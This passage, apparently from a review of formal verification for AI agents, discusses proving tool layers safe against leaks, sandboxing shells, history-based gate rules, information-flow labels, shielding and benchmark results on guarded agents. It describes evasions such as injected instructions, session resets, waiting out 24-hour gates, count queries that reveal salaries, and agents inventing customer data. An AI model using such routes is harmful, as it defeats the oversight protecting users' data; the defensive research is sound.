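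The engineer doesn't have to repeat the whole proof to find this out. If T_new describes the steps of the new tool, consecution for the enlarged system splits into two parts:

$$F \wedge (T \vee T_{\text{new}}) \Rightarrow F' \quad \text{is equivalent to} \quad (F \wedge T \Rightarrow F') \;\text{ and }\; (F \wedge T_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow F').$$

The first part is already proved. The other two conditions on an inductive invariant, about the starting states and the forbidden outcome, don't involve steps. Only the last part is new, and checking it takes one solver query, however many tools the agent has.

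| New tool | Effect | Preserves the invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| calculator | changes none of the three bits | yes |
| search_mail | sets s to 1 | no |
| search_mail, repaired | sets s and g to 1 | yes |
| shell | may set s, g and b to anything | no |
| shell in a sandbox | sets s and g to 1, cannot change b | yes |

The repaired search always closes the gate, even when the messages it finds are harmless, because the tool layer may be unable to identify which messages are confidential.

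A new tool can fail the check and still be safe. The invariant also allows a state that the original agent never reaches, in which the gate is closed and no secret is in context. A tool that failed the check only because of what it does in that state would not make a leak possible. The engineer would then run IC3 again to look for a different invariant.

Statistical evidence has no equivalent shortcut. The model's prompt includes a description of every available tool, so adding a tool changes the prompt for every task. Even a million clean test runs without the new tool are then evidence about a slightly different agent.

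### A shell can do almost anything

Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. Without further restrictions, a shell command can read the confidential file and upload it in one step. If the tool layer runs on the same machine, a command may also be able to overwrite the record of whether the gate is closed. A sound description of such a tool must let it set s, g and b to any values, so the proof fails.

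Metere's method treats the scripts that agents run in the same way. It estimates a script's effects without running it. If the script starts a program that the method has not analysed, the method assumes that the program may have any effect. It assumes the same about the whole script if the script generates and executes new code as it runs.

The proof can work again if the description includes a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach. As the last row of the table shows, the shell preserves the invariant if the sandbox has no network connection and no access to the tool layer's memory, and if the tool layer closes the gate after every command.

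But a sandbox usually has files, which survive redact just as the notes field does. If another tool reads scratch files and treats them as harmless, a shell command can copy the secret into one, and the agent can then redact, read the file and send the secret. As with the notes, the remedy is an extra bit, which records whether a scratch file may contain a secret. The tool layer closes the gate when the agent reads such a file. The proof about the tool layer also now assumes that no command can escape the sandbox, which depends on a large piece of software, often including parts of an operating system.

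### Checking one call at a time

Some companies already use solvers to analyze the rules in their tool layers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and blocks every call unless a rule permits it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the rule system in March. The rules are written in Cedar, a language that AWS designed without loops or memory so that a program can translate the rules into logical formulas.

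AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the checks. One finds rules that can never permit anything, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. Another compares two versions of the rules by looking for a request that only the new version permits. In AWS's example, a rule refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator changes it to apply only to orders over 200 units. A discount on 73 limited-edition items now goes through, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rules. The check shows that the new rules are more permissive.

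This proof covers all possible requests and assumes nothing about the model. Millstone and colleagues also use Cedar, and they prove a result about layered rules. In their design, the data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow it. Narrowing only removes permitted steps, so if the owner's rules alone exclude a forbidden outcome, no agent's rules can allow it.

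Cedar's simplicity limits what it can enforce. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar keeps no memory between requests, which limits rules that depend on the order of actions. The office agent's gate is such a rule, since whether send is safe depends on what the agent did before. Some other part of the tool layer has to record the agent's earlier actions, and checking the Cedar rules alone doesn't show whether it does so correctly.

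### Rules that depend on history

AWS has since added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar in which a rule can refer to earlier events in the same session (*Temporal policies*). For example, a rule can permit a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The gateway records the events of each session and evaluates the rules whenever a request arrives.

Assuming that the model can choose any action is a good way to find weaknesses in such rules. Suppose the office agent's gate now refuses to send if the agent has read a secret in the past 24 hours, the longest period Dogwood allows. The agent could wait until the 24 hours have passed, and if the secret is still in its context, the rule no longer blocks the send.

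Sessions create a similar gap. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore restarts with every session. The gate's history would also be reset, so if the model can influence the identifier, it can read a secret, start a new session and send the secret. The proof holds only if trusted code sets the identifier and clears the model's context whenever the identifier changes. The transition system should include both the wait and the session change as actions, although neither is a tool.

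*Sapien* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Its policies describe the sequences of calls an agent may make, rather than what it must not do. They are written in an extended form of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Sapien permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. A policy can also require values to match, such as the recipient of a payment and the supplier on an earlier invoice.

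If a tool layer enforces a rule on sequences of actions, and the enforcement code is correct, the rule needs no separate proof. A proof is necessary when the forbidden outcome is something other than breaking the rule. For example, the office agent's gate enforces "no sending while the gate is closed", but the claim that this prevents leaks needs its own proof, because it depends on what all the other tools do.

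### Checking whole workflows

Some agents follow a workflow, a fixed graph of steps in which the model chooses between branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from agents built with four common software frameworks. It turns each rule into a small automaton and searches all pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. It follows every option at each branch, so it treats the model's decision as unrestricted.

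Xavier and colleagues tested 15 rules on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 steps. The largest search had 24 pairs. The search found one violation that ten random runs had missed, in which a draft email could go forward without human review. Simpler checks of the graph's structure took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps, so workflow size is unlikely to be an obstacle.

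The extraction step is less certain. In one framework, Agentproof recognises a human review step by the word "human" in its name. It misses review steps with other names, which leads to false alarms. It could also mistake an automatic rewrite step called "humanize_text" for a review and report an unsafe workflow as safe.

*AgentVerify* (2026) has broader aims. It describes the agent as a transition system of about 120 states, with the language model as an unpredictable element inside it, and provides 23 templates for rules about memory, tools and human approval. It aims to establish whether every possible run obeys the rules, but its experiments checked recorded runs of an agent in 15 artificial scenarios. Passing such a check shows that the recorded run was safe, not that other runs would be.

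The best version of AgentVerify scored 86.67% at detecting violations. A much simpler method that checked conditions before and after each action scored 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Checking a finite record against an exact rule involves no guesswork, so the errors probably come from the rules themselves or from the software's translation of events into states, which an engineer has to design by hand. Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of their 38 studies, including this preprint, as having a high risk of bias. The preprint provides stronger evidence that the approach can be set up than that it works.

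Metere's work on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, comes closer to a proof about all runs. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. One part of the method checks that the scripts have no undeclared effects. A second builds the tool layer so that calls outside the declared capabilities can't reach any real tool. A third searches sequences of calls for a change in the world that has no approved entry in the log.

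The published software falls short of the theorems in two ways. The theorem about scripts assumes an analysis that never misses an effect, but the software searches for known patterns in the code. The third part tries every sequence, which Metere considers feasible for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls, or about 214 million sequences. But the runs it is meant to cover typically contain about 100 calls, which would allow around 10¹⁰⁴ sequences. An inductive invariant could remove this limit, because whether a change has an approved entry can be checked one step at a time.

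The definition also needs to be fixed, because Metere counts a capability as used even if the tool layer refused the call. A model that may write any call can then violate the property by writing a call to an undeclared capability. The theorem makes sense if it covers only the calls that the tool layer executes.

### A model of a product and the product itself

OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can reach through chat, is one of the few deployed agents with formal models. According to its *Formal verification (security models)*, the models cover its riskiest functions, including running commands on a user's machine. They are written in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and a program called TLC checks them by visiting every state within set bounds.

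One of OpenClaw's models covers the limit on pending requests to connect to the agent. If the code checks the limit and then adds the request without locking the list, two requests that arrive together can both pass the check when only one place is left. The safe version locks the list during both steps. Many of OpenClaw's models come with a deliberately faulty version, like the one without the lock, in which the checker has to find the fault. This guards against a model so restricted that nothing in it could go wrong.

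OpenClaw states that the models don't verify its actual TypeScript code, and that the models and code may diverge. It also states that the repository containing the models isn't publicly accessible, so outsiders can't currently repeat the checks.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have run IC3 or CEGAR on an agent's tool layer. AgentVerify mentions CEGAR only as future work, to automate the translation of events into states. Research on using language models to guide IC3 is further along. *Agentic-IC3* applies this approach to hardware designs and solved 10 of 14 benchmarks, including four that three other tools all failed to solve. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to the protocols that networked computers use to coordinate.

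*VeriGuard* (2025) comes closest to applying a software verifier to agent code. A language model writes a function that decides whether an action may go ahead, along with a set of formal constraints. VeriGuard then tests the function, verifies it against the constraints and revises it if necessary. This proves that the function satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints, which the model also wrote, are correct.

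One likely reason for the gap is that today's descriptions of agents are small. Searching 24 or 120 states is instant, so IC3 adds nothing. IC3 would become useful for tool layers that keep running totals, lists of approved recipients or counts of open requests, all of which Dogwood's rules can already involve to some extent. Another barrier is that the strongest verifiers take circuits or C programs as input, while much agent software is written in Python or TypeScript.

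### Labels that follow the data

The office agent's bit s marks the whole context as either secret or clean, whereas information-flow control labels each piece of data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present FIDES, an agent design that labels data by who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result's labels are at least as strict as those of every input. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

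In the basic version, the model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the model may have copied any part of what it read. This applies the assumption of unrestricted choice to data. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It can require that only trusted data influenced an important action, and that every recipient of a message is allowed to read its contents.

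The proof is by induction. Anything copied or computed from a secret carries a label at least as strict as the secret's, and each step preserves this invariant because mixing data never makes a label less strict.

With this rule alone, one email from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and block every important action afterwards. FIDES therefore puts untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can pass on the name without reading the emails. If it needs to know something about them, a second model without tools can read them and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker who controls the emails has at most one bit of influence.

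Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps that the agent might carry out, and let g be its combined effect on stored data. If two versions d₁ and d₂ of the data differ only in their secrets, the public parts must still be the same afterwards:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where =_L means "equal in all public data". The definition fixes the sequence of steps, so it ignores what an observer can learn from which sequence the agent chose. An agent that sends a colleague "good morning" only if a merger is going ahead reveals a secret through a harmless message. To exclude this, Costa and colleagues say, they would essentially have to forbid every tool with public effects once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets.

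FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. Without the label checks, every design tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through.

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak in CaMeL, another well-known design. Their example amounts to a program with two public switches, both on at the start. If an account balance is high, the program turns off the first switch. If the first switch is still on, the program turns off the second. The second switch therefore stays on only if the balance is high. When the balance is high, the program never runs the line that turns off the second switch, so CaMeL doesn't label that switch secret and lets the program send an email that depends on it.

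Garby and colleagues proved that their own language, LLMbda, rules out this class of error. The theorem also covers what an observer can learn from the program's choices, but not what they can learn from whether the program finishes. The proof is written in Lean, which checks proofs by computer, and the same Lean code runs the agent and calls the language model. This closes the gap between formal model and product that OpenClaw warns about.

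The theorem holds even if an attacker fully controls the model, as long as the agent's plan never uses "endorse", a command that declares untrusted data trustworthy. The developer must also label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. Some tasks, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it, are impossible without endorsement, which weakens the protection against untrusted data but not the guarantee about secrets.

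### Harm through permitted actions

A proof about the tool layer can distinguish two runs only by what the tool layer records. Suppose the office agent writes a weekly report to its manager. The tool layer records an accurate report and a misleading one as the same action, send with the gate open, and both leave all three bits unchanged. Since the model may choose any text, the tool layer can't block the misleading report without also blocking the accurate one. Similarly, if an agent writes software, the tool layer can require the code to pass its tests before release, but code with a flaw that the tests miss will also pass.

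Naming the harm in a rule does not solve this. AgentVerify's templates include the rule that the agent never answers a person deceptively, but a checker can apply it only if something has already marked the answer as deceptive. Sapien allows conditions written in plain language and has a language model evaluate them. A proof that covers every model must also assume that this second model may approve anything, so the condition excludes nothing. Such a check may still prevent a lot of harm, but the evidence for that is statistical.

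LLMbda's failures are of this kind. Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on simulated banking tasks, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, using a permitted action. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also can't pay genuine bills from files.

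Secrets can also leak through the agent's answers. In 3,621 trials with simulated versions of two business systems, Millstone and colleagues counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action took place. In their main comparison, the tool layer cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. But in four answers, the model inferred an exact protected value that the tool layer had withheld.

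In another trial, the agent used the number of search results to learn about hidden data. If an agent is allowed to ask how many employees earn more than a given amount, and can narrow the search to one person, each count shows whether that person earns more than that amount. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one salary among a million possible values, even though the tool layer never shows a salary. Millstone and colleagues can prove that a field they removed was absent from a particular response, but this is much weaker than proving that the agent learned nothing about the field.

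If the model may choose any action, it may choose to do nothing. A proof under this assumption therefore also cannot show that the agent will eventually do anything useful that depends on the model, such as answering a customer or reporting an error.

### Faults that the real model would never commit

The fault in the mail search is a real path through the tool layer, but a well-trained model might never take it. CEGAR can't dismiss the path as spurious, because replaying search_mail and then send on the real tools causes a leak. Ruling it out without changing the tool layer requires adding facts about the model's behaviour. Those facts would have to come from analysing the network, which is infeasible when the network is a language model, or from tests.

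It is unknown how many of the paths that Agentproof reports could never occur because the model would not choose the necessary branches. Xavier and colleagues did not measure this, but their results give a little evidence of a related problem. Their check for human review steps flagged 10 of the 18 workflows, and they considered some of those alarms debatable or wrong because the workflow carried little risk.

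An engineer who trusts the model can write the assumption down, for example that the model never sends mail outside the company directly after a search. The proof then holds under that assumption, and the chance of a leak in one run is at most the chance that the model breaks it. But estimating that chance relies on tests, which a new model or a clever attacker can invalidate. Closing the gate after every search removes the need for the assumption, but it also blocks some harmless messages.

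## Does blocking forbidden actions leave a useful agent?

An agent that does nothing passes every safety check, so a proof about the tool layer does not show how much blocking reduces the agent's usefulness. To measure that, an engineer has to run the agent on ordinary tasks and count how many it still finishes.

The measure that fits this purpose is the safe success rate (SSR), the share of all tasks that the agent finishes correctly without breaking a rule. Over n tasks,

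$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i),$$

where Rᵢ is 1 if the agent finished task i correctly and Vᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule on the way. Suppose the office agent has no gate, finishes 90 of 100 mail tasks, and leaks a secret in 20 of those 90. Its success rate is 90% and its SSR is 70%. With a gate, it finishes 75 tasks and leaks nothing, so its success rate has fallen but its SSR has risen to 75%. If the gate never opens, the SSR is 0.

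A harmful run and a harmless failure lower SSR equally. An agent that finishes 75 tasks safely and leaks a secret in the other 25 also scores 75%, so evaluators have to report the number of violations alongside SSR.

### The verifier-tax study

The review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that blocking forbidden actions makes agents much less useful. It reports that in one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left under 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. The data in that study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), suggest a somewhat different explanation.

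The experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers played by another language model. A task counts as correct if the company's database ends in the right state. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times under each of three designs. The first design executes every tool call. The second adds a planner and a verifier, which can reject a call and explain why. The third also gives the verifier the company's rules.

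The verifier is the same language model with a different prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway. A script then checks each run for three kinds of violation: changing data before confirming the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's consent, and inventing data such as a user ID.

| Model and tasks | Finished, no verifier | Finished safely, no verifier | Finished, verifier with rules | Finished safely, verifier with rules |
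|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The SSR was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it, so blocking did not cause the low figures. These models finished few tasks, and in three of the four rows they broke a rule in nearly every task they finished.

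Invented data was the most common violation, and the script found it in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but would not give any personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification. A verifier might not have helped, because its prompt required it to approve every search for a customer. The 94% figure, for the same model and tasks, presumably doesn't count most of these inventions, since nearly every run still contained one.

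The agents used an unsafe route around the rules with or without a verifier. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the blocked agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled. The evidence on recovery is limited in places. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 32% of 25 safety rejections in the airline tasks and from none of three in the retail tasks. The verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computation, as the designs that included it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

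This finding comes from a single study of two models far weaker than current ones, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study exactly, although several later studies ran similar tests with stronger models.

### Rules that check one step at a time

A fixed rule avoids relying on a language model as the judge. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a bank transfer and the recipient is not a family member, it must first ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

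In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous outcome in ten categories, and success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, the agent should have refused the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, so the test did not show whether a blocked agent can find another way to finish a legitimate task.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules flagged over 90% of risky programs from an agent that writes and runs code, but their counts by category add up to 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw it had been told to include. A person then reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

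Dantas and colleagues also cite a 65.37% relative reduction in unsafe behaviour by a household agent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues obtained this result by using ProbGuard to add warnings to the agent's prompt, which cut the share of unsafe runs from 40.63% to 14.07%. The share of completed tasks also fell. Without ProbGuard, the shares of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100%, which suggests that "completed" excludes unsafe runs. If so, the warnings prevented many unsafe runs but also reduced the share of tasks completed safely.

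### When blocking the next action is too late

In the laptop example, AgentSpec acts at the last moment, when the robot is about to pour. This works because the water stays in the mug if the robot does nothing. It would not work if the danger grew while the robot waited.

In ProbGuard's household example, the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Suppose it also has to fetch a parcel from a gate six minutes' walk away, and can switch off the stove only in the kitchen. A monitor that checks one step at a time lets the agent walk to the gate with the stove on, because it has been away for only six minutes when it arrives. But the walk back takes another six minutes, so the agent can no longer avoid breaking the rule. Blocking its actions at that point doesn't help, because its time away keeps increasing even if it stands still.

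Shielding finds such traps in advance. It starts from the set of safe states P and repeatedly removes every state in which no available action is certain to lead to a state still in the set:

$$W_0 = P, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{x \in W_i : \exists a\; \forall x'\; \big((x,a,x') \in T \Rightarrow x' \in W_i\big)\},$$

where a ranges over the actions available in x. In a finite system, the removals eventually stop, leaving a set W. The shield then blocks any action that could lead outside W. Each state in W has at least one permitted action, so an agent that starts in W can always avoid the forbidden outcome. W is an inductive invariant of the shielded system.

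In the kitchen example, the first state removed from W has the agent at the gate with the stove on after 10 minutes. The same state at nine minutes is removed next, and so on back to six. The agent's starting state in the kitchen stays in W because the agent can switch off the stove. The shield therefore blocks the walk until the stove is off, and then the agent can fetch the parcel. If the gate were four minutes away, the shield would allow the trip with the stove on and let the agent wait at the gate for two minutes. A cruder rule against ever leaving a lit stove would forbid that trip.

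Looking ahead requires a description of how the world changes. ProbGuard estimates this from past runs, so its predictions are statistical and are not proofs. For the office agent, looking ahead adds no protection against leaks, because refusing every call always keeps b at 0. It can still make the agent more useful, since an early permitted action may make it impossible to finish the task within the rules. A shield alone does not ensure that the task gets finished, because an agent that stays in the kitchen forever also remains in W.

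### Checking the whole plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) plans ahead for both the rules and the task. The model writes a plan as a graph of tool calls and conditions, and a program verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight reservation checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours but omits the required check that none of the flights has already been flown. Soteria rejects the plan and tells the model why.

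It can also enforce the rule that an agent must read back every file it writes. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot do this, because the agent breaks the rule by failing to make a call. While the agent works, a monitor still blocks forbidden calls, and the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

He and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The table gives their results with Claude Opus 4.6.

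| Guard | Airline, finished | Airline, finished safely | Retail, finished | Retail, finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Language model as judge (NeMo Guardrails) | 70.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 29.8% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Without a guard, Opus 4.6 finished about half the tasks safely, so the near-zero rates in Sah and colleagues' study do not carry over to stronger models. But the retail results suggest that blocking can make an agent less useful, because the SSR was lower with each of the three guards that lacked a verified plan than with no guard. Each task was attempted only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

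Soteria's lead needs qualifying because its zero violations are measured against the same rules it enforces, which He and colleagues corrected and extended while auditing the results. Soteria also cost $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On longer tasks involving files and documents, its SSR with Opus 4.6 was only 18.6%, although no guard did better.

The formal proof also seems to account for little of the gain. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the SSR was 34% without a guard and 44% with an unverified plan. Verifying the plan raised it to 46%, adding reusable sub-plans raised it to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification by itself added nothing.

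Simpler gates can also block forbidden actions with only a small drop in task success. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, after proving in Lean that its decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. The agents executed no forbidden calls, compared with at least 33 without the gate. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

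Their software can also search for a similar call that the rules allow. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the software can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. In replays, it found an alternative call and proved that the rules allowed it for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a call's arguments.

Blocking actions reduces an agent's usefulness much more when legitimate tasks need those actions. On another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents only to read data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

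*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar conflict in a banking test. Its gate refused payment to an account number that appeared only in a bill file, which stopped an attacker's payment but also the genuine one. But on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gate cut the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% without reducing task success. The total number of data-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116, so many of the original calls were evidently unnecessary. These results depend on well-written rules, since a gate that demands authentication before any action also blocks the lookup needed to authenticate.

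### Training on the rules

A gate interferes less if the model seldom proposes a forbidden call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, published in July, use one set of rules to measure, enforce and train compliance. They write the rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as G ("at every step") and F ("now or at some later step"). The rule

$$\mathrm{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathrm{F}\,\text{cite})$$

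requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. As with other liveness properties, no monitor can declare it broken during a run, so AgentLTL checks it at the end. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the broken rules divided by the weight of all the rules.

Following a procedure and getting the right answer appear to be separate skills. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow patterns with artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs, with an average compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but was right in only 43% of runs.

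One enforcement setting blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. This raised the scores of five of the seven models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, but it doesn't guarantee that forbidden calls never run. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower with it than with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can do harm by leaving a system in an inconsistent state.

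They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Half the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was for the right answer, and a quarter for resembling a correct run. On 39 tasks whose patterns did not occur in training, right answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% (from 3 tasks to 18), and the average compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803. These are the reported gains of 38 and 17.5 percentage points.

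A run can score 0.8 on compliance and still break the most important rule, so the compliance figure does not measure the share of runs that obeyed every rule. The reward also favoured right answers, so the gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to the rules alone. A trained model may still propose a forbidden call, so a company that needs a guarantee has to keep the gate that blocks such calls.

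## Can the forbidden outcome and the world be described correctly?

A proof about the office agent shows that b stays 0 in a transition system that an engineer wrote, but the company wants to know whether its secrets stay inside. "b = 1" may not cover everything the company would call a leak, and the transition system may omit something the real agent can do. A solver cannot detect either mistake, because it works only with the formulas it receives.

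### Outcomes that are easy and hard to write down

The easiest outcomes to write down are those that the tool layer records directly, such as a payment going out or a file disappearing. Each is a fact about a database or a disk that one bit can store. The wording still needs care, because a rule against calling "delete" lets an agent overwrite the file with an empty one, and a limit of 100 units per payment allows two payments of 60. An engineer can avoid both problems by forbidding a state instead of a call, such as any state in which no copy of the file's contents exists or the day's payments total more than 100 units.

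Information that a reader can infer is harder to rule out. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

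A filter could catch the name of the disease, but it would miss an email that gives only the clinic's address, from which a colleague who knows the street could work out the secret. Requiring that messages not depend on the secret is an exact definition that covers this case. But the meeting's new time depends on the appointment, so that definition would also prevent the agent from announcing the new time. Any weaker definition has to specify what the colleague already knows.

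Deception and harm have no agreed formal definition, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, including what the reader does with it. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

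Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss formulas in which a neural network defines a difficult word, such as "harmful". A proof could then show that the network labels no reachable state "harmful", but this helps only as far as the labels are right. If the harm consists of permitted actions, as with the office agent's misleading report, the tool layer records nothing that a rule could refer to.

### Translating a sentence into a formula

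People usually state what they want to forbid in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it into a formula that a checker can use. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck, because a checker given the wrong formula can report "no violation" for an unsafe plan. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the original meaning.

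Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating English descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL task has one file that defines the possible actions and their effects, and another that gives the starting state and the goal. The models received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

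A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a problem that had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. (The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B after training on examples of the task.) A planner can solve the wrong problem without reporting an error, so checking only that a file was readable and its problem solvable would have missed most of the errors.

Zuo and colleagues' program compares the meanings of two files by turning each into a graph of objects and facts and adding every fact that the goal implies. It then looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. This method ignores harmless differences in wording, but it counts some errors that are arguably about format. Models often gave the objects types that the first file did not define, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors. The 24.8% figure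 therefore makes it look as if GPT-4o misunderstood the task more often than it did.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on samples of about 60 Planetarium tasks, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 kept the meaning in 93% of tasks, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example, and Opus 4.7 did so in all of them. These task descriptions are fairly formal, but models also handle informal ones. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%.

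Translating a short description into a supplied vocabulary is therefore no longer the main obstacle. It is less clear how well models handle time and quantities. On tasks involving them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases. A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the true error rate is unknown.

The remaining errors are also hard to find without a reference file. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic to compare each file with its description. When they checked 24 outputs by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on 13, barely better than chance. It accepted three files that misrepresented the task. Their main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the critic, and a stronger one may do better.

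Small error rates add up over a list of rules. If each of 20 rules has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.96^{20} \approx 0.44.$$

People also notice a rule that is too strict more easily than one that is too lax. Users complain when a strict rule blocks their legitimate work, but a lax rule causes no trouble until the harm occurs.

A language model can make the problem worse if it writes the description of the system as well as the property. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to turn plans into transition systems and goals into formulas, then ran a model checker to decide whether each plan was valid. The verdicts were 95.9% accurate, excluding the 6.9% of cases with no usable result. Asking GPT-5 directly whether the plan was valid gave 99.6% accuracy in a third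 of the time. In several cases, the generated system passed the check but did not fully capture the plan's intent.

Quokka and *Agentic-IC3* avoid this danger because a solver tests every invariant that the model suggests, but there is no formal object to test the property itself against. The best substitute is to try the property on examples, including deliberately faulty systems like OpenClaw's, and have a person confirm that it rejects what it should.

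### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

Even a perfect translation covers only the outcomes that someone thought to forbid. To find them, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving vehicles. STPA looks for harm that arises from interactions between parts, even when no part fails. For the calendar agent, the steps are:

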